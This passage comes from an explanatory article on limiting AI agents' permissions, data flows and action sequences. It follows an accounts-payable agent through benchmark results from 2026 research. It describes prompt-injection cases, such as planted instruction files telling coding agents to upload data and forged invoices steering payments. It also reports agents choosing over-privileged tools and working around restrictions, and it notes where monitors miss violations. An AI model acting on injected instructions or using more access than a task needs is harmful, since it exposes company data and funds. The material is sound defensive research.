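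Noyan used 500 prompts for training and 100 for testing, and compared three classifiers. The first was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan fine-tuned it in about fourteen minutes on one modest graphics processor. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, which received the list of permissions and six examples in its prompt. The third, a baseline, was a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

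| Result on 100 test tasks | Baseline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one over-grant | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks with at least one under-grant | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average excess weight per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.881 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, and F1 combines it with the share of needed permissions that the classifier granted, both averaged over the permissions. The two language models are level on F1, since a half-point gap is not meaningful with 100 test tasks. But Haiku more often grants permissions a task doesn't need, while RoBERTa-large more often withholds ones it does. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate for that reason, and because a company can run it on its own machines and freeze its version.

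Noyan calls Haiku a frontier model, but it was the small model in its family and about a year old at the time of the test, so the result doesn't show that a small classifier can match the best general models. Noyan also argues, more persuasively, that the classifier reads the task and never has to judge the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't need to improve every time the agent does.

Thresholds control the balance between the two errors. The classifier scores each permission from 0 to 1, and the system grants it only if the score meets the threshold. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8 for the riskiest tier, 0.6 for the middle and 0.4 for the lowest. Suppose the classifier gave both `export_ledger` and `read_supplier` a score of 0.7 for the June job. The tiered thresholds would correctly withhold the export and grant the supplier records. A flat threshold of 0.5 would grant both, and a flat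 threshold of 0.8 would withhold both.

The table's figures for the two language models come from a looser setting (0.7, 0.5 and 0.3) than the recommended one. The recommended setting cut RoBERTa-large's excess weight from 0.63 to 0.53 without increasing under-grants. A flat setting of 0.8 cut it further, to 0.42, but left 27% of tasks without something they needed.

Noyan then measured how much exposure each approach removed, compared with giving every task all fifteen permissions. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9%, the classifier alone 84.2%, and the two together 84.4%. The extra 0.2 points are a loss, because they come from two tasks where the ceiling took away a permission the task needed.

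The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is a good argument for lists per task, but the second figure is less impressive than it sounds because most tasks need very little access. The classifier granted permissions worth about 4.9 of the 31 points per task on average, of which about 0.5 was excess, and any method that grants sparingly will score well on this measure. Few companies would start from all fifteen permissions. Role ceilings are a more realistic starting point, and compared with them, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

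The system also missed the standard that Noyan had set before the experiments, which required a precision of at least 0.90 and under-grants in fewer than 10% of tasks. No setting of either language model met both conditions. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915 with under-grants in 21% of tasks. Using a fixed list of approved cases for one permission, sending external email, improved these figures to 0.940 and 18%. If one task in five stops because the agent lacks a tool, employees will soon ask for the wide permissions to be restored.

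The prohibitions had no effect when applied after RoBERTa-large, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan argues that a backstop should be judged with the other layers switched off. With the classifier bypassed, the prohibitions removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the role ceiling in three departments and nothing in the other three. They also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments where they had an effect. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both members of the forbidden pair. They were blocked because the role held both and the prohibition removed one.

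The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem. A rule against combining `export_ledger` with `send_email` would remove email from a role list that contains both, so a task that only sends payment confirmations would fail. Noyan suggests applying such rules while the agent works, blocking the second tool only after the agent has used the first, but did not test this.

Better classifiers may not help much with the remaining over-grants. One permission, reading the database, accounted for 34% of the excess weight. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan proposes splitting the permission by data sensitivity.

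The biggest weakness is the evidence. The company is fictional, a language model generated the prompts, and the training and test tasks come from the same six departments. The prompts are also all honest. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will over-grant if an attacker can alter the task description, but the experiments do not measure how often this happens.

### Whether agents choose narrow tools unaided

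Several benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents do not reliably pick the narrowest tool that would do the job, so an unneeded permission can matter even when no one has hijacked the agent.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. It organised the agents' abilities into skills, written modules that describe a type of task, its limits and the usual tools. In the first test, the model chose one of twenty skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, for each of 1,543 requests, it received a skill with its full description and chose tools from an inventory of 56 or 62. Narrow and broad options deliberately overlapped, so a model could often complete a request with either. The models were not told to minimise privilege and could not see the privilege levels.

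The agent chose a skill with more privilege than necessary or gave no usable answer in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The failure rate for tools was 45% to 67%. Vague or convenience-oriented wording made failures much more common. The skill descriptions stated what each skill allowed, but the models often went beyond them. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limits.

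The tool test's strict scoring counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even a harmless one. Li and colleagues also write that the models almost never failed by being too cautious, but their own figures contradict this. They do not count an incomplete set of tools as a failure, yet by subtraction 17% to 29% of answers had one. A model left to write its own tool list would thus include too many tools in some cases and too few in others.

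Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used a cleaner design. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task by itself. They also made low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and watched the agent for up to five turns. They counted it as a failure when the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

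Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed most often, at 65%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The temporary errors caused many of the failures. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In the June job, the equivalent would be an agent that gets a timeout from `read_supplier` and then exports the whole ledger to find a bank account number.

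Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 57% of the time in the tool test by Li and colleagues and less than 10% of the time in the one by Yang and colleagues. Picking a complete set from about sixty overlapping tools is harder than picking one from six, and the scoring also differs. Neither number is a good estimate of how often a particular company's agent will overreach.

Ordinary safety training does not seem to stop agents from using more privileges than a task needs. When Yang and colleagues trained agents to refuse harmful tasks, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67% to 11%, but its use of excessive privileges fell only from 69% to 63%. A second model used excessive privileges more often after the training. This makes sense, because an agent that reads a calendar with an administrator's tool is not carrying out a harmful request that it could learn to refuse. Instructing agents to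 use minimal privileges helped, but less so after tools had failed. Training specifically on the choice of tools worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of excessive privileges to 27%.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, also trained a small model, but measured authority in more detail than a tool list can. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, executing code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. A run's score on each dimension is the highest that any of its actions reached. The excess is

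excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

separately for each dimension. An agent that uses less authority than the task's allowance gets no credit for it, so it can't make up for reading a secret by writing fewer files.

After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.5% of held-out runs safely, up from 64.4%. On the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, however, its rate of excessive privilege barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. The rate fell to 38.1% only after another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, and to 26.7% with an added instruction about privileges. Restraint learned on one type of task evidently does not transfer well to another. The model also came from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% on a smaller internal check. Tu and Tu recommend this training only in addition to permission gates and sandboxes.

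AuthBench (Yan and colleagues, 2026; an unrelated benchmark has the same name) comes closest to addressing who should write the list of permitted tools. In it, models must infer the permissions for a task before work starts. According to Tu and Tu, frontier models withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not.

### Testing a list by removing a tool

One way to find excess permissions is to take a permission away and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for coding agents, which often read instruction files stored with a project. An attacker can add a line to such a file that tells the agent to upload data before it finishes. The system translates the file's requests into separate permissions and runs the task in a sandbox with all of them. It then restores the project and repeats the run once for each permission, removing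 only that permission and keeping the agent's instructions the same.

A permission p is unnecessary for the task if

the full run passes ∧ the run without p passes ∧ access without p ⊊ access with p

The sign ⊊ means that the first set is strictly smaller. This condition matters because permissions can overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, it can still read a file in that folder after its separate permission for the file is withdrawn, so a successful run would not show whether the task needs the file.

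For the accounts-payable agent, the test would take nine runs on a copy of the company's data, one with all eight tools and eight that each leave out a different tool. If the run without `export_ledger` still produces the correct drafts and holds, the June task doesn't need that tool.

A failed run is much less informative. The agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time, so the failure does not prove that the missing tool was necessary. Removing tools one at a time also does not show which ones can be removed together. For example, if the exported ledger includes suppliers' bank details, the agent can do the bank check with either the export or `read_supplier`. Each tool would look unnecessary when removed alone, but removing both would make the check impossible.

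The result depends on the quality of the test of success. If none of the sample invoices has altered bank details, the run without `read_supplier` will pass, and the company will remove a tool it needs. Shi and colleagues also require the tests to be independent of the file under inspection, because otherwise an attacker could declare the upload to be part of the task.

Their system flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 benign ones. Checking a benign file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. However, the evaluation used a single model and tested every file on the same task, renaming one function in a small program. Uploading an archive is easy to rule out as unnecessary for that task, but a large task with many legitimate needs would be a harder test. Shi and colleagues note that a permission with no use in one task may be essential in another.

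### When the list is too strict

Davidovich and colleagues studied the opposite error by putting coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. They tested twelve combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times per policy. The strictest policy in their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, denied agents administrator rights and let them write to only a few folders and reach only approved internet addresses. This policy was the same for all tasks, unlike a list derived from each task.

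Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible for any agent, however capable, because the policy forbade something the task required. The other 82 remained possible, but in 32 of them the benchmark's own solution no longer worked and the researchers had to find another.

Under the strictest policy, the success rates of all twelve agents fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%. Excluding the seven impossible tasks, success rates still fell by 2 to 14 points.

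The agents seldom gave up when they met a restriction. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. On two tasks they examined closely, the researchers traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code. An accounts-payable agent without `read_supplier` might similarly spend an hour piecing together bank details from old invoices, then draft payments based on its guesses.

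The agents in this experiment had no information about the policy and received each restriction as an ordinary error. They might waste less effort if the gateway's error message included which tool is unavailable and whom to ask for it, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test that.

They found that replaying a known solution under the new policy, before any agent runs, predicts the trouble with little effort. Where the benchmark's own solution still worked, agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8% before and 71.8% after). Where that solution failed but another existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The finance department could similarly take the log of a month that someone processed correctly and check each recorded call against the list for June. A refused call to `read_supplier` would reveal the gap before the agent started work.

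## Setting limits on data

Even with only the five tools it needs for June, the accounts-payable agent can open the wrong supplier's file or put the right bank account in the wrong place. Suppose it makes this call, and S-2087 is a caterer that sent no invoice in June:

`read_supplier(supplier_id="S-2087")`

The tool list allows the call because it includes `read_supplier`. The call should still fail because the June job doesn't require the caterer's bank details.

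An agent can also send data it is allowed to read to the wrong place. The agent has to read a printing firm's account number to draft a payment to that firm. If it then copies the number into the free-text reference of a payment to another supplier, that supplier will see it on a bank statement. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a similar case with an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. An agent that deploys software has a legitimate reason to read the key, but should send it only to the deployment service.

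### Why the context matters

The idea behind such limits comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004, 2009), which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in line with the norms of its context, and not simply on secrecy or personal control. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that remember earlier conversations. If a user describes a health problem to get advice, the system may use the information for that advice, but using it later to draft an email to a colleague breaks the norms under which the user disclosed it, even though the system's access was legitimate.

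*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters that the theory uses to describe each flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information and the transmission principle (the conditions for passing the information on). When the agent drafts the printing firm's payment, the company sends the firm's bank details to its own payment system to pay the firm. The misplaced reference involves the same data subject and type of information, but the recipient is another supplier.

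An agent left to judge each data flow for itself may share private information with the wrong people. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The models shared the information with the rightful recipients, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

The norms aren't always easy to write down, though. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant contexts may be hard to identify in advance when an agent works across many of them at once. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree on what violates privacy. Norms are much harder to write for a personal assistant that reads its owner's messages, calendar and medical letters than for an accounts payable agent, where the company's payment rules settle most questions.

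### Four limits for each kind of data

For each kind of data, the intent model should fix which records the agent may use, for what purpose, how much of them, and where the results may go. For the June job, the entries might be:

| Data | Records | Purpose | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Dated 1 to 30 June 2026 | Matching and drafting payments | Each June invoice | Matching, payment drafts, reasons for holds |
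| Purchase orders | Those that June's invoices cite | Matching | The cited orders only | Matching, reasons for holds |
| Bank details | Suppliers on June's invoices | Checking the account and paying | One account per supplier | Payment drafts only |

The limit on records stops the call for S-2087. However, the gateway shouldn't take the list of June's suppliers from the invoices alone, because anyone can send an invoice. If a forger put the caterer's number on a fake invoice, the caterer would count as a "supplier on June's invoices". The limit is safer if it also requires a purchase order that the company itself issued to that supplier.

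Purpose is the hardest of the four limits to check because, as with purpose-based access control, the gateway can't rely on the purpose an agent states. The purpose entry still helps the person who writes the other three limits and anyone who reviews the log.

A cap on how much data the agent can read matters most when the limit on which records it can read is loose. If the company lets the agent look up any active supplier, a cap of 40 lookups would still stop it from copying the whole supplier file.

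*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) shows that a short policy can express most of these limits. In its banking example, permission to send money covers two purposes (paying a bill and sending a payment), requires a balance check first, lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The recipient must also be supported by trusted context, such as the user's request, so an account number that appears only in a retrieved document doesn't qualify.

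On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the data, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4 as the agent, and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3 with GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy didn't restrict a particular argument or left a field unlabelled. The protection therefore depends on how carefully someone writes the policy for each tool.

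### Deriving the limits from the request

Handwritten limits work for a monthly job, but not for a request that nobody foresaw. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits from the request itself. OAuth is the standard that many websites use to let an application act for a user. It can let an agent make transfers, but the permission typically covers any amount and any recipient. A newer extension lets a permission specify exact values, but that doesn't help if the user wants to pay "a quarter of my balance" and nobody has looked up the balance yet.

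Their system, PAuth, treats the text of the task as the authorisation. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the task, and the agent passes it to both banks. The signature prevents the agent from changing the text.
2. On each bank's server, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model receives only the task and the descriptions of the tools, so an instruction hidden in a web page or document can't reach it.
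3. Ordinary code then reduces the program to the parts that determine one particular call. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. Chase's slice allows a transfer to the Citi account of the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope", which records both the value and the call that produced it.
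5. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks the condition, works out that the amount should be 300 dollars and compares this with the request.

If the agent requests 301 dollars, or 300 dollars for someone else, the call doesn't match the slice and Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

For the June job, the slice for a payment draft might allow

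create_payment_draft(account = S.account, amount = I.total)

if I.date is in June, I.total ≤ 5,000 and S is the supplier of I

Here, I stands for an invoice that `read_invoice` returned, and S stands for a record that `read_supplier` returned. The task fixes the account number even though the clerk never typed one. If a forged invoice contains a different account number and the agent uses it, the draft fails.

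PAuth would need to be adapted for this job. Its programs have no loops, so the translating model writes out each repeated step, but the number of June invoices may be unknown when the clerk submits the task. The company could submit a separate task for each invoice.

The system's protections also disclose some data. Every server involved sees the task, and Chase learns the user's Citi balance from the envelope. Sharma and colleagues argue that a server can't check an agent's work without knowing the task, and that the user accepts the disclosure by linking the two accounts. This argument is reasonable for two banks, but less so if the task describes a medical condition and one of the servers belongs to a shop.

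### Indirect references

The task "Pay the bill in the file" is a problem for PAuth because the server derives the slice from the task text alone, which doesn't include the payee or the amount. If the server accepted whatever values the agent later found in the file, anyone who could edit the file could choose the payee. PAuth therefore inserts a placeholder that no real value can match, and the payment goes to the user for approval.

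The agent can avoid this interruption by reading the file first. It then rewrites the task with the payee and amount filled in and highlighted, and the user checks and signs the new version. An injected instruction could still affect the rewriting, so the protection depends on the user noticing a wrong account number.

A lookup that returns a definite field doesn't need this treatment. In one test task, the user wants to refund 10.00 to a friend but doesn't give an account number. The bank's signed list of transactions shows who sent the 10.00, so the slice can refer to that sender.

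The slice can use an invoice's total if the company's invoice system stores it as a field. If `read_invoice` returns a scanned page that a model has to interpret, the server can't predict the value. Even a signed total proves only that the invoice system supplied the figure, not that the supplier delivered the goods, so the agent still has to match the invoice with the purchase order.

### The test of PAuth

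Sharma and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called AuthBench. It has 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and 634 adversarial calls. These calls change a payee or an amount, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition.

| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Adversarial calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to be fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

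"Stopped" means that the system asked the user, who could still approve the call by mistake.

The 71% is the more realistic figure for ordinary requests. The researchers rewrote the other 29 tasks, which contained indirect references or left out details such as which channels a new colleague should join. For example, they added the new amount to a request to update the rent for next month. Users often ask an agent for help because they don't want to look up such details.

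The perfect score against adversarial calls shows that the checking works when the slice is right. Two of the authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but these tasks were clear and self-contained. The translation cost less than four cents per task with each of the four models they tried. Sharma and colleagues argue that a faulty translation would almost always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule would be unlikely to match an attacker's exact values by chance. This is convincing for a wrong account number, but not for a missing condition. If the model left out "only if the invoice matches", the slice would accept drafts for unmatched invoices.

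### Following the data

PAuth checks values against the task. Information-flow control, an older technique, instead attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program processes it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that list who may read a piece of data and who could have written it. If the agent produces z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

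readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only someone who may read both sources may read the result, and anyone who could have influenced either source could have influenced the result. A call that sends data d to a group of recipients R passes if

R ⊆ readers(d)

which means that every recipient must be a permitted reader.

Suppose only the payment system may read bank details, while the payment system, the clerk and the supplier may all read an invoice. A payment draft that combines the two may go only to the payment system. The payee also sees the free-text reference on a payment, so the gateway would block another firm's account number from that field.

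CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this tracking with a strict separation between planning and reading. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program before the agent has read any data. Tool results go into variables, and the planning model receives only the variables' names. A second, "quarantined" model can read the contents, for instance to find the total on an invoice, but has no tools. An instruction in the invoice to export the ledger can't add a step to the program because the planning model never receives it. The instruction might still lead the quarantined model to return a false total, so CaMeL also checks the values passed to each tool call against policies on data flow.

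The separation rules out some useful work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on the results of tool calls. An agent couldn't carry out the instruction "do everything on my to-do list", because it would have to read the list before it could plan. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner read a variable's contents, but everything the planner does afterwards carries that variable's label, which may block later calls.

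#### When labels spread too far

Labels spread easily because nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped a language model's answer, so the system has to assume that all of them did. In the June job, the agent compares the account on an invoice with the one in the supplier's record and holds the payment if they differ. The message "held because the bank details are new" draws on the supplier's record, so it gets the same label as the bank details and the clerk is not allowed to read it.

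FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question that allows only a yes or a no, and the label records that the answer is a single bit. A policy can then release that bit to the clerk while withholding the account number. Security researchers call this kind of controlled release declassification. Someone has to decide which answers are harmless enough to release, since a long series of yes-or-no questions could reveal the whole number.

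Dividing the work among several agents also helps, but only to a degree. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents, without any language models, to see how far restrictive labels spread. The labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to the agents that needed it, and when only certain agents handled sensitive data. For instance, a small separate agent could do all the supplier lookups for June. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

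#### What the tracking costs

Kolluri and colleagues estimate that designs like CaMeL and FIDES complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo than an unprotected agent. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the unprotected agent gets credit for tasks in which a careful company would have made it ask for permission. They therefore counted only the tasks that agents finished without any human approval. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of tasks this way. FIDES finished 50%, because its labels showed that many actions were safe. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59%. It tells the agent about the labels and policies so that the agent can take them into account when planning.

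Tracking could therefore save work for a company that already requires someone to approve every payment draft, but it adds work for one that lets its agent run freely.

Newer designs may let agents complete more tasks under such limits. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares its own system, ELBA, with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from 2026. With policies switched on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. ELBA lets an agent alternate between reading and acting, and lowers the agent's privileges once it has read untrusted data.

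All four models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's standard attacks even without policies, so these attacks no longer show what tracking adds. The researchers then simulated a worst case by forcing part of the ELBA agent to obey the injected instructions. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. That is a large loss if successful injections are rare, although one fraudulent payment could do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

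### Content may inform an action but not authorise it

Correct data is not always enough for an agent to act on. Suppose the printing firm really has changed banks and its June invoice shows the new account. The agent still has no authority to pay into that account until someone at the company has confirmed the change.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to make this distinction "authority confusion". As with Zhu and Wang's certificates, what the agent reads may inform an action, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise it. For example, a document that describes an external web address as an "audit" endpoint doesn't authorise the agent to send reports there.

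AIRGuard examines each tool call before it runs. It identifies the type of action, its target, its likely effect and the material that prompted it. It then checks for a current authorisation from a trusted source that covers all four. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, and the estimate can only make the decision stricter. A log of earlier actions helps it catch sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

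Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 honest tasks in areas such as finance, law and coding:

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with AIRGuard | Honest tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% and 6% | 94% and 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% and 1% | 90% and 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% and 4% | 86% and 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% and 3% | 90% and 78% |

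The loss of 11 to 18 percentage points in completed honest tasks is substantial. With Sonnet, AIRGuard prevented about six successful attacks per hundred malicious tasks, but the agent completed 18 fewer honest tasks per hundred. Most companies' agents receive far more honest tasks than malicious ones. On a second benchmark, AgentTrap, the loss was at most 4 points.

Giving the agent the same rule as an instruction had much less effect. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, it reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17% without reducing the number of honest tasks completed. But a guard outside the model also works only if it detects the danger. In most of the AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded with the two GPT models, AIRGuard had not identified the decisive action as risky.

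### Facts the agent can work out

An agent can stay within every limit on records and still infer information it was never meant to have. In TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, the technology chief of the security vendor Token Security describes a retailer's sales assistant that has no access to personal details. When asked which customers are likely to cancel their subscriptions, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchases to produce a list of specific people. This is a vendor's illustration, not a measured result, but the mechanism is plausible.

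June's invoices contain similar material. A law firm bills for advice on redundancies, a consultant bills for a "site closure review" and a removal company sends a deposit invoice. The agent is allowed to read all three, and together they suggest that the company is about to close an office.

Flow labels deal with part of this problem. If the agent writes a note based on the three invoices, the note may go only to people who are allowed to read all three. But the note's label can't become stricter than its sources require. If the clerk may read each invoice, the clerk may also read the note, even if it reveals the planned closure, which only the board knows about. The labels don't record that the conclusion is more sensitive than any of the facts behind it.

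The intent model can forbid particular combinations of data, for example by keeping legal invoices out of a task that covers other suppliers, but only if someone thought of those combinations in advance. For a routine job, restricting the form of the output is more promising. If the agent may produce only payment drafts and payment holds, with the reason for each hold chosen from a fixed list, it has little room to mention a closure. A research assistant that has to write free text can't work under that restriction.

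Nobody can write a complete list of the facts that an agent must not infer, or check what it has concluded but not expressed. An agent may also leave out a sensitive fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it using what they already know. *PrivacyFlow* describes this problem and proposes that the agent simulate what each recipient might conclude before it sends anything. This could catch obvious cases, but the agent has to guess what the recipient knows.

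An agent's actions can also reveal facts. If the clerk sees that the agent checked one supplier's bank details and then held the payment, the clerk can guess that the details have changed, whatever reason the agent gives. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks through the sequence of tool calls. To guarantee against them, a system would essentially have to stop an agent that had read secret data from calling any tool whose effects an outsider might observe. The accounts-payable agent reads bank details before drafting each payment, so it could hardly draft any payments under that rule.

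## Describing the expected course of action

Limits on tools and data apply to one call at a time, so an agent can skip a necessary step without violating them. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads a June invoice for 4,100 euros, the purchase order and the supplier's record, then drafts a payment to the correct account without calling `match_invoice`. All four calls use permitted tools on permitted data, and the amount is under the ceiling, but without the matching step the company may pay for forty chairs when it ordered fourteen.

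A behaviour profile describes the action sequences expected of an agent. A deviation is an action or sequence that the intent model doesn't cover. Deviations can occur without any hostile input. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of this, in which individually permitted actions together break a rule.

A company can write the profile of an agent's expected behaviour itself, have the agent commit to a plan before it starts, or learn the profile from records of past runs. If the company writes the profile, it can specify exactly what matters, but only if someone thinks of it. The agent's plan fits the task but may be a bad one. A learned profile includes habits that nobody wrote down, some of them bad.

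### The June job as a state machine

A state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The main path for one invoice in the June job is:

new → invoice read → order read → supplier read → matched → drafted

The full machine also needs a state for invoices that the agent puts on hold:

| State of the invoice | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New | `read_invoice` | Invoice read |
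| Invoice read | `read_purchase_order` | Order read |
| Order read | `read_supplier` | Supplier read |
| Supplier read | `match_invoice` finds a match | Matched |
| Supplier read | `match_invoice` finds no match | Held |
| Matched | `create_payment_draft` | Drafted |
| Any state except new | The agent repeats an earlier read | No change |

No row leads from "supplier read" to "drafted", so a draft without a match is a harmful deviation. A second draft for the same invoice is also a deviation because no row leads out of "drafted".

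The last row covers harmless repetition. If the agent reads a purchase order twice because the first attempt timed out, the company loses only a second of computing time. Without that row, the machine would treat the second reading like the missing match.

The table is still too strict. An agent that reads the supplier's record before the purchase order does nothing wrong, but the table has no row for it. Adding the missing states works for two reads, but *n* steps that can happen in any order need 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten steps. A shorter description leaves out the full path and states only the requirement that no draft may exist for an invoice until the agent has read the invoice's purchase order and supplier record and found a match.

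Each invoice also needs its own copy of the machine. If the agent had a single machine for the whole job, a successful match for one invoice would allow a draft for another.

Giving the agent the procedure as an instruction is worthwhile but doesn't replace checking that the agent follows it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites a benchmark, FlowBench, in which even strong models struggled to follow the workflows they received. It also describes earlier systems that turn a written procedure into a graph and restrict the agent's actions at each point. In *PolicyGuide*, a separate verifier tracks the workflow and reports missing steps to the agent.

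### MI9: sequence rules and drift checks

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework developed in the model risk department of the bank Barclays. Two of its six parts deal with the course of an agent's work.

The first, the conformance engine, turns each written rule into a state machine. A rule can specify the type of event, the required order and a time limit. In the main example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager doesn't approve the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine reports a violation. The rules usually cover fewer than ten events so that people can audit them.

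In the example, the clock starts when the agent calls the transfer tool, so unless something else holds the transfer back, the money may be gone by the time the machine reports a problem. Wang and colleagues also identify each machine by the agent it watches, so a rule for the June job would have to compare invoice numbers as well. They claim that late events can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That is hard to reconcile with the 60-second rule, since an approval that reached the monitor late would look like a missing one.

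The second part looks for drift, a change in the agent's overall pattern of behaviour. For each goal, the system records how often the agent uses each tool and the order of its events. It then checks recent behaviour against the record for the same goal, so it compares a December export with other year-end work, not with the June matching. When the agent declares a new goal, the system checks the claim against the agent's behaviour and outside context before changing the baseline. Otherwise an injected instruction could change the goal and the baseline at once.

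For counts of events, the comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the normal distribution of tool calls, Q is the recent one and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally calls each of its five tools once per invoice, so each accounts for 20% of calls. If it stops matching altogether, the other four tools rise to 25% of calls each and the divergence is about 0.11, which a monitor could easily detect. If it skips the match for just one invoice out of 300, the divergence is less than a millionth, so the drift check would miss an error that the state machine would catch. Drift checks are better for gradual changes that break no rule, so MI9 treats drift as a reason for closer monitoring or a human review.

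In 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, while two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. These numbers deserve little weight because Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the scenarios and judged the governance logs, which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced. The two competitors also received less information about the agents' reasoning. The "false positive rate" of 0.0121% is false alarms divided by detections, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work MI9 would interrupt. MI9 blocked only about 58% of attempted violations while they were happening. The headline figures cover the whole framework, so they don't show how much the state machines or the drift check contributed.

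### VIGIL: rules compiled from written specifications

Many companies already have written procedures. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such text enforceable, focusing on the written skills that agents follow. A skill might require the agent to validate a file before using it, but normally nothing enforces that requirement.

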